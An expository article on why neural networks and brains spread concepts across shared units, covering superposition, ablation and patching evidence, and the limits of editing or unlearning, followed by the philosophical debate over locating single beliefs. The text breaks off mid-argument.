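# Why neural systems spread concepts across circuits, and what that means for editing them

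## What it means for a concept to be in one place or in many

A neural network is a large set of simple, connected units. Brains are neural networks, and engineers build artificial ones as computer programs, including the language models behind today's chatbots. Both kinds learn from experience, and they can learn a language, what a dog is, or where Paris is. Neuroscientists, psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists have long argued over where in the network such knowledge is. One view is that each concept has its own place. The rival view is that a concept is a pattern over many units, which also serve other concepts. The answer matters to anyone who wants to change what a network knows, because if concepts share units, removing one may also change others.

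### Units, weights and layers

A unit is a single neuron, biological or artificial. How strongly it responds at a given moment is its activation. Each connection has a weight, which is the strength (positive or negative) with which one unit's activation affects another's. In the artificial networks that Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, describes, a unit multiplies each incoming activation by the weight of its connection, adds up the results and passes the sum through a function that keeps it within bounds:

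aᵢ = f(bᵢ + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ aⱼ)

Here aᵢ is the activation of unit i, wᵢⱼ is the weight of the connection from unit j to unit i, bᵢ is unit i's baseline, and f is the bounding function. To train the network, a program goes through many examples, repeatedly comparing the network's output with the right answer and moving every weight and baseline a small step in the direction that best reduces the error. The weights then hold what the network has learned. Learning in brains also changes the strength of connections, though by other means.

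Artificial networks usually arrange their units in layers, each feeding the next. The activations of one layer, written as a list of numbers, form a vector. *Geometry of Distributed Representations* (Bau, 2024) points out that in a simple network of this kind, that vector fully determines what happens in later layers, which is why researchers often study a whole layer at once instead of unit by unit.

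Most current language models are transformers, described here following *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). A transformer takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. It turns each token into a vector, which begins that token's residual stream, a running total to which every later layer adds. The stream does no computing itself. Layers read from it, compute something and add the result back in, and whatever a layer adds stays there unless a later layer removes it. Attention layers alternate with MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. An attention layer contains several attention heads, which work in parallel and move information from one token's stream to another's. With the text "The Colosseum is in", for example, heads can carry information from "Colosseum" to the last word, where the model has to predict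 "Rome". An MLP layer is a bank of ordinary units that processes each token's stream separately. At the end, the model converts the stream into a score for every possible next token.

### Four animals, coded two ways

Suppose a network has to represent a dog, a cat, an otter and a goldfish. The obvious method is to give it four units, one for each animal. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, call this a local representation, and they grant that it is easy to understand, since the structure of the network mirrors the structure of the knowledge. Three units are enough, however, if each unit stands for a set of animals:

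| | Has fur | Lives with people | Takes to water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cat | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Otter | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Goldfish | 0 | 1 | 1 |

This is a distributed representation. The pattern in which all three units are active represents the dog, so no single unit stands for it, and each unit helps represent three animals.

The two schemes respond differently to damage and to learning. If the dog unit in the local scheme is destroyed, the network loses only the dog. If the water unit in the distributed scheme is destroyed, no animal disappears altogether, but the network can no longer tell a dog from a cat. Now suppose the network has an output unit for "chases balls", and a trainer teaches it that dogs chase balls by raising the weight from each active unit by 1. In the local scheme, only the dog's connection changes. In the distributed scheme, the dog's total input to the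 output unit rises by 3, and the totals for the cat, the otter and the goldfish rise by 2 each, though the trainer taught the network nothing about them. Hinton and colleagues consider this spillover one of the main advantages of distributed representation. A person who learns that chimpanzees like onions will think it likelier that gorillas do, and a network with similar patterns for the two apes generalizes in the same way without any extra mechanism. When the spillover is unwelcome, it is called interference.

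The units in the table have meanings that can be put into words, but units in a distributed code need not. Olah (2023), in a note also called *Distributed Representations*, describes several codes for coloured shapes that the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe devised in 1989. One has a unit for each colour and a unit for each shape, much like the table. Another uses only four units and gives each coloured shape an arbitrary pattern across them, just as four binary digits can stand for sixteen numbers. No unit in that code means "red" or "square". Single units often do not match single features, a feature being a property of the input that the network represents, though Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) remark in *Toy Models of Superposition* that it would be very convenient if they did. One reason for the mismatch is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units by giving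 them overlapping, nearly perpendicular directions in its activations.

### Spread, backed up, shared

According to LibreTexts' *Local versus Distributed Representations*, the philosopher Tim van Gelder found in 1991 that writers used the word "distributed" in several senses, some of which fit representations that nobody would call distributed. To discuss editing, we need separate names for three properties.

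A concept is *spread* when it consists of activation in many units. Changing a few of those units leaves most of the pattern intact, which is also why such networks survive damage so well. To change the concept properly, an editor has to adjust many units together by the right amounts.

A concept is *backed up* when several components or layers can each produce it. *Degeneracy and Redundancy in Active Inference* gives the example of lifting a cup, which a person can still do after injuring one hand because either hand will do. Something similar happens in language models. In one well-studied task, the model must end a sentence with the right name. When researchers disabled an attention head that normally supplies the name, another head that had hardly been involved supplied it instead. The replacement is usually partial. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda,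 2024) reports that one study put it at about 70 per cent of the lost effect. An editor who disables one component may therefore find that another produces the concept instead.

Weights are *shared* when they serve many concepts, so editing one concept can damage others. Bullinaria gives a small demonstration with a network that learns to pronounce written words. Partway through its training, extra practice on "dint" improved its performance on "tint", because both need the same short vowel. Practice on "pint" made its performance on "tint" worse, while practice on "comb", which has little in common with "tint", made almost no difference.

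These properties can occur separately. A concept might be spread over a thousand units that do nothing else, and an editor who found them all could delete it without harming anything else. Another concept might be stored in two units, either of which is enough on its own, so that it is backed up but hardly spread. The definition in Hinton's *Lecture on Distributed Representations and Coarse Coding* combines spreading with sharing, so that each concept involves many neurons and each neuron is involved in many concepts. That combination is the hard case for an editor, and evidence that a concept is spread over many neurons doesn't show that those neurons are shared.

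### Capacities, concepts and facts

It also matters whether one is looking for a capacity, a concept or a fact. Language is a capacity, which a person or a model can apply to an endless range of sentences. Paris is a concept, and "Paris is in France" is a fact that links two concepts. A finding about where one of these is located may not hold for the others.

In 1986, Hinton and colleagues argued that distributed representation is compatible with the evidence that different brain regions do different jobs, because some readers had thought the two conflicted. Mental images and sentence structures might well occupy different modules, while two mental images would be different patterns over the same units of one module. They described such representations as "local at a global scale but global at a local scale". A neurologist who shows that language depends on certain areas of the left hemisphere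 has not shown whether a single neuron represents "Paris".

Facts are different again, because they are stored in the network's weights. In the scheme of Hinton and colleagues, one module holds a pattern for whoever does the liking and another holds a pattern for what they like. Learning that chimpanzees like onions means changing the connections so that the chimpanzee pattern in the first module goes with the onion pattern in the second. When the patterns are not active, only the weights remain. Since each weight helps to store many patterns, Hinton and colleagues conclude that nobody can point to the place where a particular memory is stored. Someone who has found the pattern for Paris in a network's activations may still not know which weights store the fact that Paris is in France.

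Heimersheim and Nanda show how easily an experimenter can confuse these questions. They discuss activation patching, in which an experimenter saves a model's activations from one text and inserts some of them while the model processes another. Take "The Colosseum is in" again. Patching in activations from an Italian version identifies the parts of the model that track the language of the text. Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" identifies the parts that process the landmark and recall facts about it. Comparing "in the city of" with "in the country of" identifies the parts that determine which fact the model recalls. The answer to "Where is the Colosseum in this model?" can therefore depend on which texts the experimenter compares.

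### Necessary, sufficient, selective

Claims about where a concept is located rest on evidence of selectivity, necessity or sufficiency. A part of a network is selective for something if it responds more to that thing than to others, which researchers can establish by recording alone. Establishing necessity or sufficiency requires intervention. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines a part as necessary for a behaviour if removing the part makes the behaviour disappear, and as sufficient if the behaviour occurs when only that part is active. To test necessity, researchers disable the part in a model (ablation), silence a group of neurons in an animal, or study patients with damage from illness or injury (a lesion). To test sufficiency, they activate the neurons or, in a model, patch the part's normal activations into a run in which everything else lacks the relevant information.

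Selectivity is the weakest of these. Models that handle several languages contain units that respond mainly to one of them, and *Decodable But Not Detachable* (2026) summarises what different groups found when they intervened on such units. One group switched them off, and the model got worse at that language. Another, Le and Li, found in 2026 that units chosen in the same way had almost no effect specific to their language. A third group found that such units were enough to steer which language the model writes in. So a unit may respond mainly to French, and even be usable for making the model write in French, without the model's French depending on it.

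A part of a circuit can also be necessary for an output without being sufficient for it, and vice versa. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with two imaginary circuits. In the first, the output needs both A and B. Disabling either one breaks the output, but restoring only one in a corrupted run doesn't bring it back, so a test of sufficiency misses both. In the second, either A or B is enough. Restoring either one brings the output back, but disabling only one changes nothing, so a test of necessity misses both. Such backups have complicated brain research too. Genon, Reid and colleagues (2018) recount in *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region* that neuroscientists once hoped lesions would reveal the areas necessary for a task and brain scans the sufficient ones. Since different neural systems can produce the same behaviour, many came to accept that "there may be no necessary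 and sufficient brain area" for any given function.

Even clear evidence that a part is necessary does not show what the part does. Jonas and Kording (2017) demonstrated this in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* using the processor of an early video game console, a chip that engineers understand completely. In a simulation, they removed its transistors one at a time and checked whether each of three games would still start. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Some of the rest were necessary for only one game. It would be a mistake to call one of these a "Donkey Kong transistor", because the transistors carry out simple operations such as addition, and that game needed an operation that the others did not.

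### What a double dissociation adds

Suppose that damage to some area ruins a patient's performance on one task and spares another. The area may be specific to the first task, or the first task may simply be harder, so that damage to machinery both tasks share affects it sooner. In 1955 the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber proposed a stronger test, which requires a second patient, with damage elsewhere, who has the reverse pattern. *Double Dissociation* (Davies, 2010) traces the test's later history. The standard pair of patients, HM and KF, comes from memory research. After an operation that removed parts of both temporal lobes, HM could repeat a string of six digits but could not commit new events to long-term memory. KF, who had an injury to the left parietal lobe, could not reliably repeat two digits, yet formed new long-term memories normally. KF's case was very hard to reconcile with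 psychologists' earlier assumption that everything entering long-term memory first passes through the short-term store that digit-repetition tests measure.

A difference in difficulty between the tasks cannot easily explain why two patients show opposite patterns. But if performance on one task holds up under mild damage and then drops sharply, while performance on the other declines steadily, a mildly and a severely damaged patient can show opposite patterns even when both tasks depend on the same system. Comparing the patients with each other on each task guards against this mistake. Patient A should do better than patient B on one task, and B should do better than A on the other.

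A double dissociation still doesn't prove that there are two separate modules. In 1995 David Plaut trained a single network to get from written words to their meanings, then damaged it. *Commentary on Thomas* reports that cutting one set of connections hurt performance more on abstract words, and cutting another set hurt it more on concrete words, even though both kinds of word used both sets, in different proportions. Bullinaria regards the dispute over this result as largely about terminology. In Bullinaria's own simulations, fully distributed networks generally produced only one-way dissociations once small-scale artefacts were removed, except when common irregular words competed with rare regular ones. The safest reading of a double dissociation is that the two tasks depend differently on the two damaged parts. Davies treats the further conclusion that the tasks have separate modules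 as an inference to the best explanation, which other evidence can overturn.

Researchers now run the same test on language models, where they can choose which units to disable. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) reports ablations across 46 tasks in six models. Disabling the units that mattered most for language tasks caused grammatical errors but left reasoning largely intact, while disabling those that mattered most for physical reasoning produced well-formed sentences with wrong conclusions. This is good evidence that the two capacities depend on partly different units. It leaves open how either set of units holds a single concept, and whether anyone could remove one concept without affecting related ones.

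## Why learning puts many concepts in the same weights

In networks that learn from examples, each weight usually serves many concepts. An engineer could instead build a network with separate weights for every concept, which would be easy to edit. Theorists have found several reasons why learning leads to shared weights, most to do with efficiency and one to do with chance.

One reason is that a network with distributed concepts can learn a new one without a spare unit. Learning makes small changes to many existing weights until a new pattern becomes stable. With one unit per concept, the network would need a spare unit that already had the right connections. Hinton and colleagues calculated that in a network of a million units, each connected to ten thousand others at random, the chance that at least one unit connects to all six units in a particular set is one in a million.

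Old knowledge can survive these changes because they are small. Their effects add up for the new pattern but mostly cancel for an unrelated one, where some help and some hinder. They do not cancel for a similar pattern, which is why learning about chimpanzees also affects what the network produces for gorillas. Hinton and colleagues extend the example by supposing that the chimpanzee pattern has one part common to all apes and another peculiar to chimpanzees. The fact that chimpanzees like onions does not indicate which part it belongs to, so learning it changes the weights from both. If the network later learns that gibbons and orangutans dislike onions, the corrections undo the change in the ape part and leave it in the chimpanzee part. The network therefore restricts the fact to chimpanzees only after it has learned that similar animals differ.

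### Coarse coding

Sharing can also make a representation more accurate. Suppose a network has 100 units to represent the position of a dot on a square sheet. An obvious method is to divide the sheet into a ten-by-ten grid and assign one unit to each cell. A dot that moves straight across the sheet passes through ten cells, so the network can distinguish ten positions along the way. Suppose instead that each unit responds to dots anywhere inside a large circle, and that the circles are scattered at random and overlap. If their radius is a quarter of the sheet's width, the dot's path cuts through about 50 of them, and the set of active units changes about 80 times. The combination of active units therefore locates the dot much more precisely than the grid does, even though each unit on its own is less precise.

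Hinton and colleagues call this coarse coding. For n units whose zones have radius r, representing something with k dimensions, they found that

accuracy ∝ n · rᵏ⁻¹

An edge in three-dimensional space has six dimensions, which cover its position, orientation and end point, so doubling the radius of the zones makes its representation 32 times as accurate. With one unit per cell, accuracy grows only with the kth root of the number of units. The same principle applies to things without a position, such as the four animals, for which each unit stood for a set of animals.

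Coarse coding fails when many dots are on the sheet at once, because every circle then contains several and the pattern of active units no longer shows where they are. Hinton and colleagues suggest as a rule of thumb that the circles should be about as wide as the gaps between dots present at the same time. Neighbouring dots also activate nearly the same units, so they tend to have nearly the same effects on the rest of the network, which is useful only where similar things ought to have similar effects.

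### Damage and recovery in the network of 1986

To see how such a code behaves when damaged, Hinton and colleagues trained a small network to go from the spelling of a word to its meaning. It had 30 letter units, 20 middle units and 30 meaning units. Each of 20 three-letter words activated three letter units, and its meaning was a random set of meaning units, each included with probability 0.2. After long training, the network produced exactly the right meaning 99.9 per cent of the time. Each word used many middle units and each middle unit helped represent many words, even though there were enough middle units for each word to have its own.

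Removing one middle unit typically raised the error rate slightly for several words without deleting any of them. In 10,000 tests with a unit missing, the network failed 140 times, and 83 of those failures produced the exact meaning of another word. Connections among the meaning units favoured complete, familiar meanings, so a slightly wrong input could settle into the wrong one. Hinton and colleagues compare this to deep dyslexia, a result of some kinds of brain damage, in which a person who sees the word PEACH may say "apricot".

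Next they added random noise to every weight into or out of the middle units, and accuracy fell from 99.3 to 64.3 per cent. (The starting figure is lower than before because they made the network respond faster.) Retraining restored performance much faster than the original training had improved it from the same level. When they left a few words out of the retraining, errors on those words also fell substantially. The experimenters had paired spellings and meanings at random, so the network could not have inferred the omitted meanings from the practised ones. Hinton and colleagues call this spontaneous recovery and treat it as a signature of distributed representation, because practising one word would not improve another if each had its own unit.

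Stone and Jupp (2007) proved in *Free-Lunch Learning* that this kind of recovery is to be expected in linear networks, whose output is a weighted sum of the inputs. Damage moves the weights in a random direction away from values that worked. Relearning some of the associations reverses the part of that displacement that affected them. The remaining displacement is smaller, so on average it does less harm to the other associations stored in the same weights. If a network with 100 weights has learned 100 random associations and partly lost them, relearning 50 removes on average about half of the error on the other 50. With two weights and two associations, relearning one improves the other 68 per cent of the time. This probability approaches certainty as networks grow, provided the numbers of associations grow with them.

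Stone and Jupp cite an experiment in which volunteers learned an unfamiliar keyboard layout, partly forgot it and then relearned some of the keys. Their memory of the other keys improved too, but not all studies of people have found such an effect.

### Two patterns in four weights

A network with four weights and one output is enough to show what sharing means for an editor. Suppose it should give the output 1 for each of two input patterns:

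x₁ = (1, 1, 1, 1)

x₂ = (1, 1, 1, −1)

A Hebbian learning rule changes each weight in proportion to the product of its input and the desired output. Here each pattern adds a quarter of itself to the weights, so that a pattern stored alone would give exactly 1. The result is

w = (x₁ + x₂)/4 = (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0)

Each pattern now gives 1.5, with 1 from its own contribution and 0.5 from the other's. Suppose an editor wants to remove x₂ from the network and keep x₁. The table lists some attempts and their effect on a third pattern, x₃ = (1, 1, −1, 1), which was not used in training.

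| | Weights | Output for x₁ | Output for x₂ | Output for x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After learning | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| First weight set to zero | (0, 0.5, 0.5, 0) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| x₂'s own contribution subtracted | (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Exact edit | (1/6, 1/6, 1/6, 1/2) | 1.0 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Exact edit that protects x₃ | (1/8, 1/8, 1/4, 1/2) | 1.0 | 0 | 0.5 |

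Setting the first weight to zero weakens x₁ and x₂ equally. Subtracting exactly what x₂ added to the weights still leaves x₂ with an output of 0.5, entirely because it overlaps with x₁. An exact edit is possible, but it requires the last weight to be 1/2 and the other three to add up to 1/2. The table gives the solution closest to the original weights. This solution changes every weight and moves the output for x₃ from 0.5 to 0.67, whereas the subtraction left x₃ unchanged. Removing the rest of x₂ without disturbing x₁ meant changing the weights in a direction that also affects x₃.

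An editor who knew about x₃ could have protected it too, as the last row shows. Precise edits are therefore possible with shared storage, but only if the editor knows what to preserve, and four weights can satisfy at most four independent constraints. The same problem arises in rewriting facts in language models, where there are billions of weights and nobody has a complete list of what to protect.

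### Superposition in a toy model

The patterns in this example overlap by design. Elhage and colleagues built the networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* to find out when training itself produces overlap. Their basic model squeezes n features through m hidden units, with m smaller than n, and then has to reproduce the original values:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Here x lists the values of the features, h holds the activations of the hidden units, and each column of the weight matrix W is one feature's direction among those units. The vector b holds the baselines, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The matrix WᵀW measures how much the features' directions overlap. Its diagonal entries show how strongly each feature comes through, and its other entries measure the interference between features. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) describes how this interference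 grows when training packs more features into the same units.

Two properties of the data, sparsity and importance, determine the outcome. Sparsity is the probability that a given feature is absent from an input. Importance, Iᵢ, multiplies the squared error for feature i, and training minimises Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)² over all inputs.

The simplest case has two equally important features and one hidden unit. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, calculate the error when each feature is either fully present, with probability p, or absent. If the unit represents only one feature, the expected error is p. The unit can instead represent both, with one feature pushing it to +1 and the other to −1. ReLU then separates them perfectly unless both are present, in which case they cancel and both outputs are zero. The expected error is 2p², which is smaller than p whenever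 p is below one half. For features present 5 per cent of the time, sharing the unit reduces the error from 0.05 to 0.005. This reduction depends on ReLU, since the best linear readout misses half of the variance in each feature.

Elhage and colleagues also trained networks to fit five features into two hidden units. When the features were common, training gave the two most important ones directions at right angles and dropped the other three. When five equally important features were each present only 5 per cent of the time, the network kept all of them and arranged their directions as a regular pentagon, 72 degrees apart. The overlap between two directions of length 1 is the cosine of the angle between them. If only feature 1 is present, at full strength, WᵀWx therefore comes to

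(1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31)

ReLU turns the negative values into zeros, leaving two small false signals of 0.31. A baseline of −0.31 would remove them as well, but it would also lower feature 1 to 0.69. Longer direction vectors can partly make up for that drop. The squared overlaps, added over all ordered pairs of features, come to 7.5. Shi and colleagues show that five vectors of length 1 in a plane cannot have a smaller total. By the measure that Elhage and colleagues use, each feature has two-fifths of a dimension.

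The more serious problem arises when features occur together. If features 1 and 3 are both fully present, their directions add up to a vector that points exactly along feature 2, at 0.62 of its full strength. The hidden units are then in the same state as if feature 2 were present alone at that strength, so no later layer could distinguish the two cases. This seldom matters when features are so rare that about nine in ten of the inputs containing any feature contain only one. Coarse coding also depends on features rarely occurring together.

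### When a feature gets a unit to itself

When features are common, the network gives each of the most important ones its own dimension and doesn't represent the rest. As features become sparser, it also represents less important ones in shared dimensions, and the more important ones gradually start sharing dimensions too. Elhage and colleagues found sharp transitions between these outcomes.

In the basic model, one can rotate all the directions together without changing the output, so nothing makes features line up with individual units. They can line up when each hidden unit has its own ReLU. In one such experiment, a network with 40 hidden units had to compute the absolute values of 100 features. Each unit represented a single feature when the features were common, but several when they were very sparse. At intermediate sparsity, the units for the most important features tended to be pure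 while others were mixed. Many mixed units had a large weight for one main feature and small weights for some secondary ones. A researcher who looked only at what activated such a unit most strongly would conclude that it had a single meaning.

Elhage and colleagues expect superposition and mixed units to carry over to full-sized networks. They are much less sure that the pentagons and other tidy shapes will, since these may be partly specific to the toy model.

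### Composition and superposition

Distributed representations can save units in two different ways, which Olah calls composition and superposition. In composition, a network represents an item by combining features that mean something on their own, as in the table of animals. In superposition, separate features overlap in the same units, whether or not they are related.

Composition and superposition compete for a layer's states. A layer of m on-off units has 2ᵐ possible states. If n features can occur in any combination, the layer needs 2ⁿ states, so n cannot exceed m. If only one item ever occurs at a time, each state can stand for a different item. Four units can therefore represent either four features that combine freely or sixteen items that occur one at a time. Sparse features lie between these extremes because most of their combinations rarely occur, which frees those states for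 more features. Olah points out that people often credit distributed representations with both good generalization and holding more features than units. The generalization comes from composition and the extra capacity from superposition, so a network gets more of one only by giving up some of the other.

This distinction separates two kinds of side effect from an edit. Changing what the network associates with fur should affect dogs, cats and otters, because they share the fur feature. Superposition can also spread the edit to things unrelated to fur. Elhage and colleagues found that features which usually occur together received directions at right angles where there was room, and neighbouring directions where there was not. Features that never occurred together tended to overlap in opposite directions. Later work complicates this. According to Shi and colleagues, Prieto and colleagues found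 in 2026 that features which occur together can help to reconstruct each other, and that a shortage of space can lead training to group them in clusters. An edit might therefore unintentionally affect a closely related feature or one from an entirely different context.

### How far sharing can go

Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, proved how many features can be active at once in a version of the toy model that only has to register which ones are present. With d hidden units, n features and well-spread directions, the limit is about d/log n if the active features are chosen at random, but only about √d if it must hold for every possible selection. Ignoring constant factors, 10,000 units shared by a million features could handle about 700 active features in the typical case and 100 in the worst case. A network can therefore work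 almost as if its features were separate, and the overlap causes errors only when too many features, or an unlucky combination of them, are active together.

Those limits concern storing features in activations, and computing with overlapping features takes a much larger network. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) summarises bounds that Adler and Shavit proved in 2024 for a broad class of tasks, including logical operations on pairs of features. To compute m′ outputs, a network needs at least on the order of √(m′ log m′) units and m′ log m′ weights, whereas storing m′ features takes a number of units that grows only with log m′. Shi and colleagues add that the bound applies to a network design that must be able to carry out every task in a family, so a network specialised for one task may be smaller. Still, the bound suggests that learned computations cannot overlap in a network's weights nearly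 as densely as features can in its activations.

Researchers have disputed whether training actually finds shared computations, as Shi and colleagues recount. In 2025 Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 hidden units to apply a simple function to each of 100 features. It did better than a network that handled 50 features perfectly and ignored the rest, which suggested shared computation. Bhagat and colleagues showed in 2026 that the advantage came from a quirk of the set-up that mixed the inputs together, and it disappeared when they removed the mixing. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim then trained a network on the clean task. With the usual squared error, it handled half the features and ignored the others. When they raised errors to the fourth power, which penalises large ones more heavily, training did produce a shared code. Each feature used 5 to 7 of the 50 units, and each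 unit handled 10 to 12 features. They understood this code well enough to move one feature's activation pattern onto another feature's units, and in every pair they tested the strongest output switched to the second feature. Overlap did not prevent a precise intervention once they knew the code, though their network was very small.

Features can share a unit even when a network has room to separate them. In 2024 Lecomte and colleagues studied networks with enough units for every feature to have its own. The random starting weights may favour the same unit for two features, and training can then keep them there. This may partly explain why the network of 1986 shared its 20 middle units among 20 words. Shi and colleagues note that nobody has measured how much of the mixing in real models comes from crowding and how much from other causes. A unit that responds to several unrelated things is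 therefore weak evidence that a network is short of space. Where crowding does occur, it causes interference. *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters* (2025) reports that spreading a fixed number of weights over more units reduces this interference and improves performance.

There is some evidence of crowding in language models themselves. Liu and colleagues argued in 2025 that if a model packs in features with evenly spread directions, its error should fall in proportion to 1/m as its width m grows. In open language models they measured an exponent of 0.91, close to the predicted 1. Shi and colleagues caution that the analysis covers only the last stage of the model, which turns vectors into scores for tokens, and that it treats each token as a feature. The toy model also leaves out concepts that lie along curves or take up several dimensions, which other researchers have found in language models.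 Its features are known in advance, whereas researchers have to estimate a real model's features with tools such as sparse autoencoders.

### What to expect from an edit

On this theory, editing one concept should also affect others, especially similar ones. French (1991), in *Using Semi-Distributed Representations to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Connectionist Networks*, argued that overlap directly causes catastrophic forgetting, in which new training destroys what a network learned earlier unless it is also retrained on the old material. Reducing the overlap reduces the forgetting. An edit is a small piece of new training, so it should do similar damage on a smaller scale, mostly where patterns overlap most. After an edit to a model's beliefs about chimpanzees, the obvious check is whether its beliefs about gorillas have changed too. Superposition makes some of the damage harder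 to find, because it lets features share units when they rarely occur together, and a test written for the edited concept will rarely include those other features.

Deleting a concept is also likely to leave part of it behind. In the four-weight network, x₂ still produced half of its intended output after the editor subtracted everything x₂ had contributed. Hinton and colleagues give a more general reason to expect this. They describe remembering as constructing the pattern that best fits a cue, using weights that many other memories have also shaped, and they see no sharp line between recalling something and plausibly reconstructing it. A network might therefore produce a deleted fact by filling it in from related knowledge. An editor who wants to prevent that may have to damage the related knowledge too.

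Finally, relearning should be easy. After the subtraction, x₂ needs only half as much training to return to an output of 1 as it would in a blank network. Retraining on a few deleted items may also bring back others, as it did in 1986. Stone and Jupp's proof covers random changes to the weights, but deliberate deletion moves them in a chosen direction, so this prediction needs testing on language models that have undergone unlearning. Stone and Jupp also proved that learning entirely new associations restores less, on average, than relearning some of the old ones, which suggests a control for the test. If practice on a few deleted facts revives the rest and practice on an equal amount of new material does not, the deleted knowledge was probably still in the weights.

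## Philosophical arguments about finding or inserting a single belief

People usually talk about beliefs as if each could be gained or lost separately. Henry, for example, might wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. But if his brain stores many facts in the same weights, it is hard to say exactly what has gone missing. Some philosophers have concluded that if memory works this way, there may be no such things as beliefs. An older argument, about a surgeon who tries to add one belief to a man's brain, reaches a similar-sounding conclusion for a reason unrelated to weights.

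### Propositional modularity

The example of Henry comes from Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*. They use the term propositional modularity for the everyday assumption that beliefs are separate, meaningful states that cause behaviour and other beliefs. They accept that a belief needs background knowledge, since nobody could believe that the car keys are in the refrigerator without knowing about cars and refrigerators. But given that background, one belief can come or go while the rest stay the same.

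The assumption about causes is the most demanding part. In one example, Inspector Clouseau hears the butler claim that he spent the evening at the village hotel and took the morning train back. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service. Either belief is enough for him to conclude that the butler is lying. People ordinarily assume that there is a fact about which belief led him to that conclusion, and that the other may have played no part.

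Most psychological models of memory before the 1980s fitted this assumption. In a semantic network, for instance, each proposition has its own node, with labelled links to the concepts it involves. A researcher can delete one node without changing the others, or check which nodes were active during a particular inference.

### Sixteen propositions, then seventeen

Ramsey and colleagues trained a small network to judge whether simple propositions about animals are true. Network A had 16 input units, four hidden units between input and output, and one output unit. Eight of the input units coded the animal and eight coded the property. Training continued until the output was above 0.9 for each of ten true propositions and below 0.1 for each of six false ones. Network B had the same training with one more true proposition, "Fish have eggs". These are some of the codes:

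| | Animal | Property | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs have fur | 11000011 | 00001111 | True |
| Cats have fur | 11001100 | 00001111 | True |
| Fish have scales | 11110000 | 00110000 | True |
| Cats have gills | 11001100 | 00000011 | False |
| Fish have eggs (B only) | 11110000 | 11001000 | True |

Many of Network A's weights and hidden units contribute to its output for any one proposition, and each of them also contributes to its output for many others. Ramsey and colleagues conclude that no part of the network is the belief that dogs have fur, and that it therefore makes no sense to ask whether that belief played a role in the network's output for another proposition. They also could not find the seventeenth belief by comparing the two networks, because the weights differed in many places and in no pattern that matched the added proposition. Both networks classify "dogs have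 fur" as true, as would countless others with slightly different training, but Ramsey and colleagues saw nothing in the weights that all of these networks would have in common. A psychological law about everyone who believes that dogs have fur would then have no natural group to cover.

Ramsey and colleagues made a conditional claim about people. If networks like these are the best account of human memory, and not just of the hardware that runs a system of separate beliefs, then nothing in the mind matches the ordinary idea of a belief. Beliefs would then turn out not to exist, like phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off. Philosophers call this view eliminativism. Ramsey and colleagues did not argue that human memory is like this, and thought it too early to tell.

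The comparison between the two networks is weaker evidence than it seems, because networks trained separately from different random starting weights usually end up with different weights even when they learn the same things. A better test would be to add the seventeenth proposition to Network A itself. This is possible because the first two property units are inactive in all sixteen original propositions. An editor could change only the weights from those two units, setting them to shift each hidden unit's activation in whichever direction raises the output. Network A would then classify "Fish have eggs" as true and give exactly the same answers as before to the other sixteen. It would also classify "Dogs have eggs" as true, because the new weights have the same effect whatever the animal. The method works only because no other property uses those two units, so an editor could not use it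 to add "Cats have gills".

### Can one belief be active while another is idle?

The philosopher Andy Clark replied that individual weights are the wrong level to look at. Researchers can record the hidden units' activations for many inputs and group similar patterns together. Two networks with very different weights may group their inputs in the same way, and so have something in common. In Network A, "Dogs have fur" produces the pattern (21, 75, 73, 12) across the four hidden units, and one might take this pattern to be the network's belief.

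Ramsey and colleagues had considered a proposal of this kind and objected that an activation pattern lasts only while the network is processing the proposition, whereas people believe for years that kangaroos are marsupials without thinking about it. A network's disposition to produce the pattern does last, but all its dispositions depend on the same weights, and Ramsey and colleagues could see no way for one to be active while another is not. Stich (1994), in *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism*, added that activation patterns change gradually during training, so Clark would have to explain when a network begins to represent something and whether it can do so by degrees. Grouping activations may well show what two believers share, but it doesn't show which belief Clouseau relied on.

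Clark proposed a different test, by which a belief caused an action if the person would not have acted without it. Someone who sees a car crash and calls the emergency services would not have called without believing that there had been a crash, but would still have called without believing that cats have fur. The test gives each belief its own causal role even if all of them are mixed together in storage. Stich (1991) objected in *Do True Believers Exist?* that the test fails for Clouseau. Suppose that his belief about the train led him to his conclusion. Without it, he might have remembered that the hotel was closed and reached the same conclusion, so the test would wrongly imply that the train belief was not a cause. Tests of necessity fail in the same way for circuits with backups. In a semantic network, a researcher could avoid the problem by checking which node was active, but a network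 with shared weights has no separate node for each belief.

Forster and Saidel (1994), in *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*, attacked the assumption behind this difficulty. They read Ramsey and colleagues as assuming that when the units and connections that encode one representation are active, every other representation encoded in them must be active too. Forster and Saidel built a small network as a counterexample.

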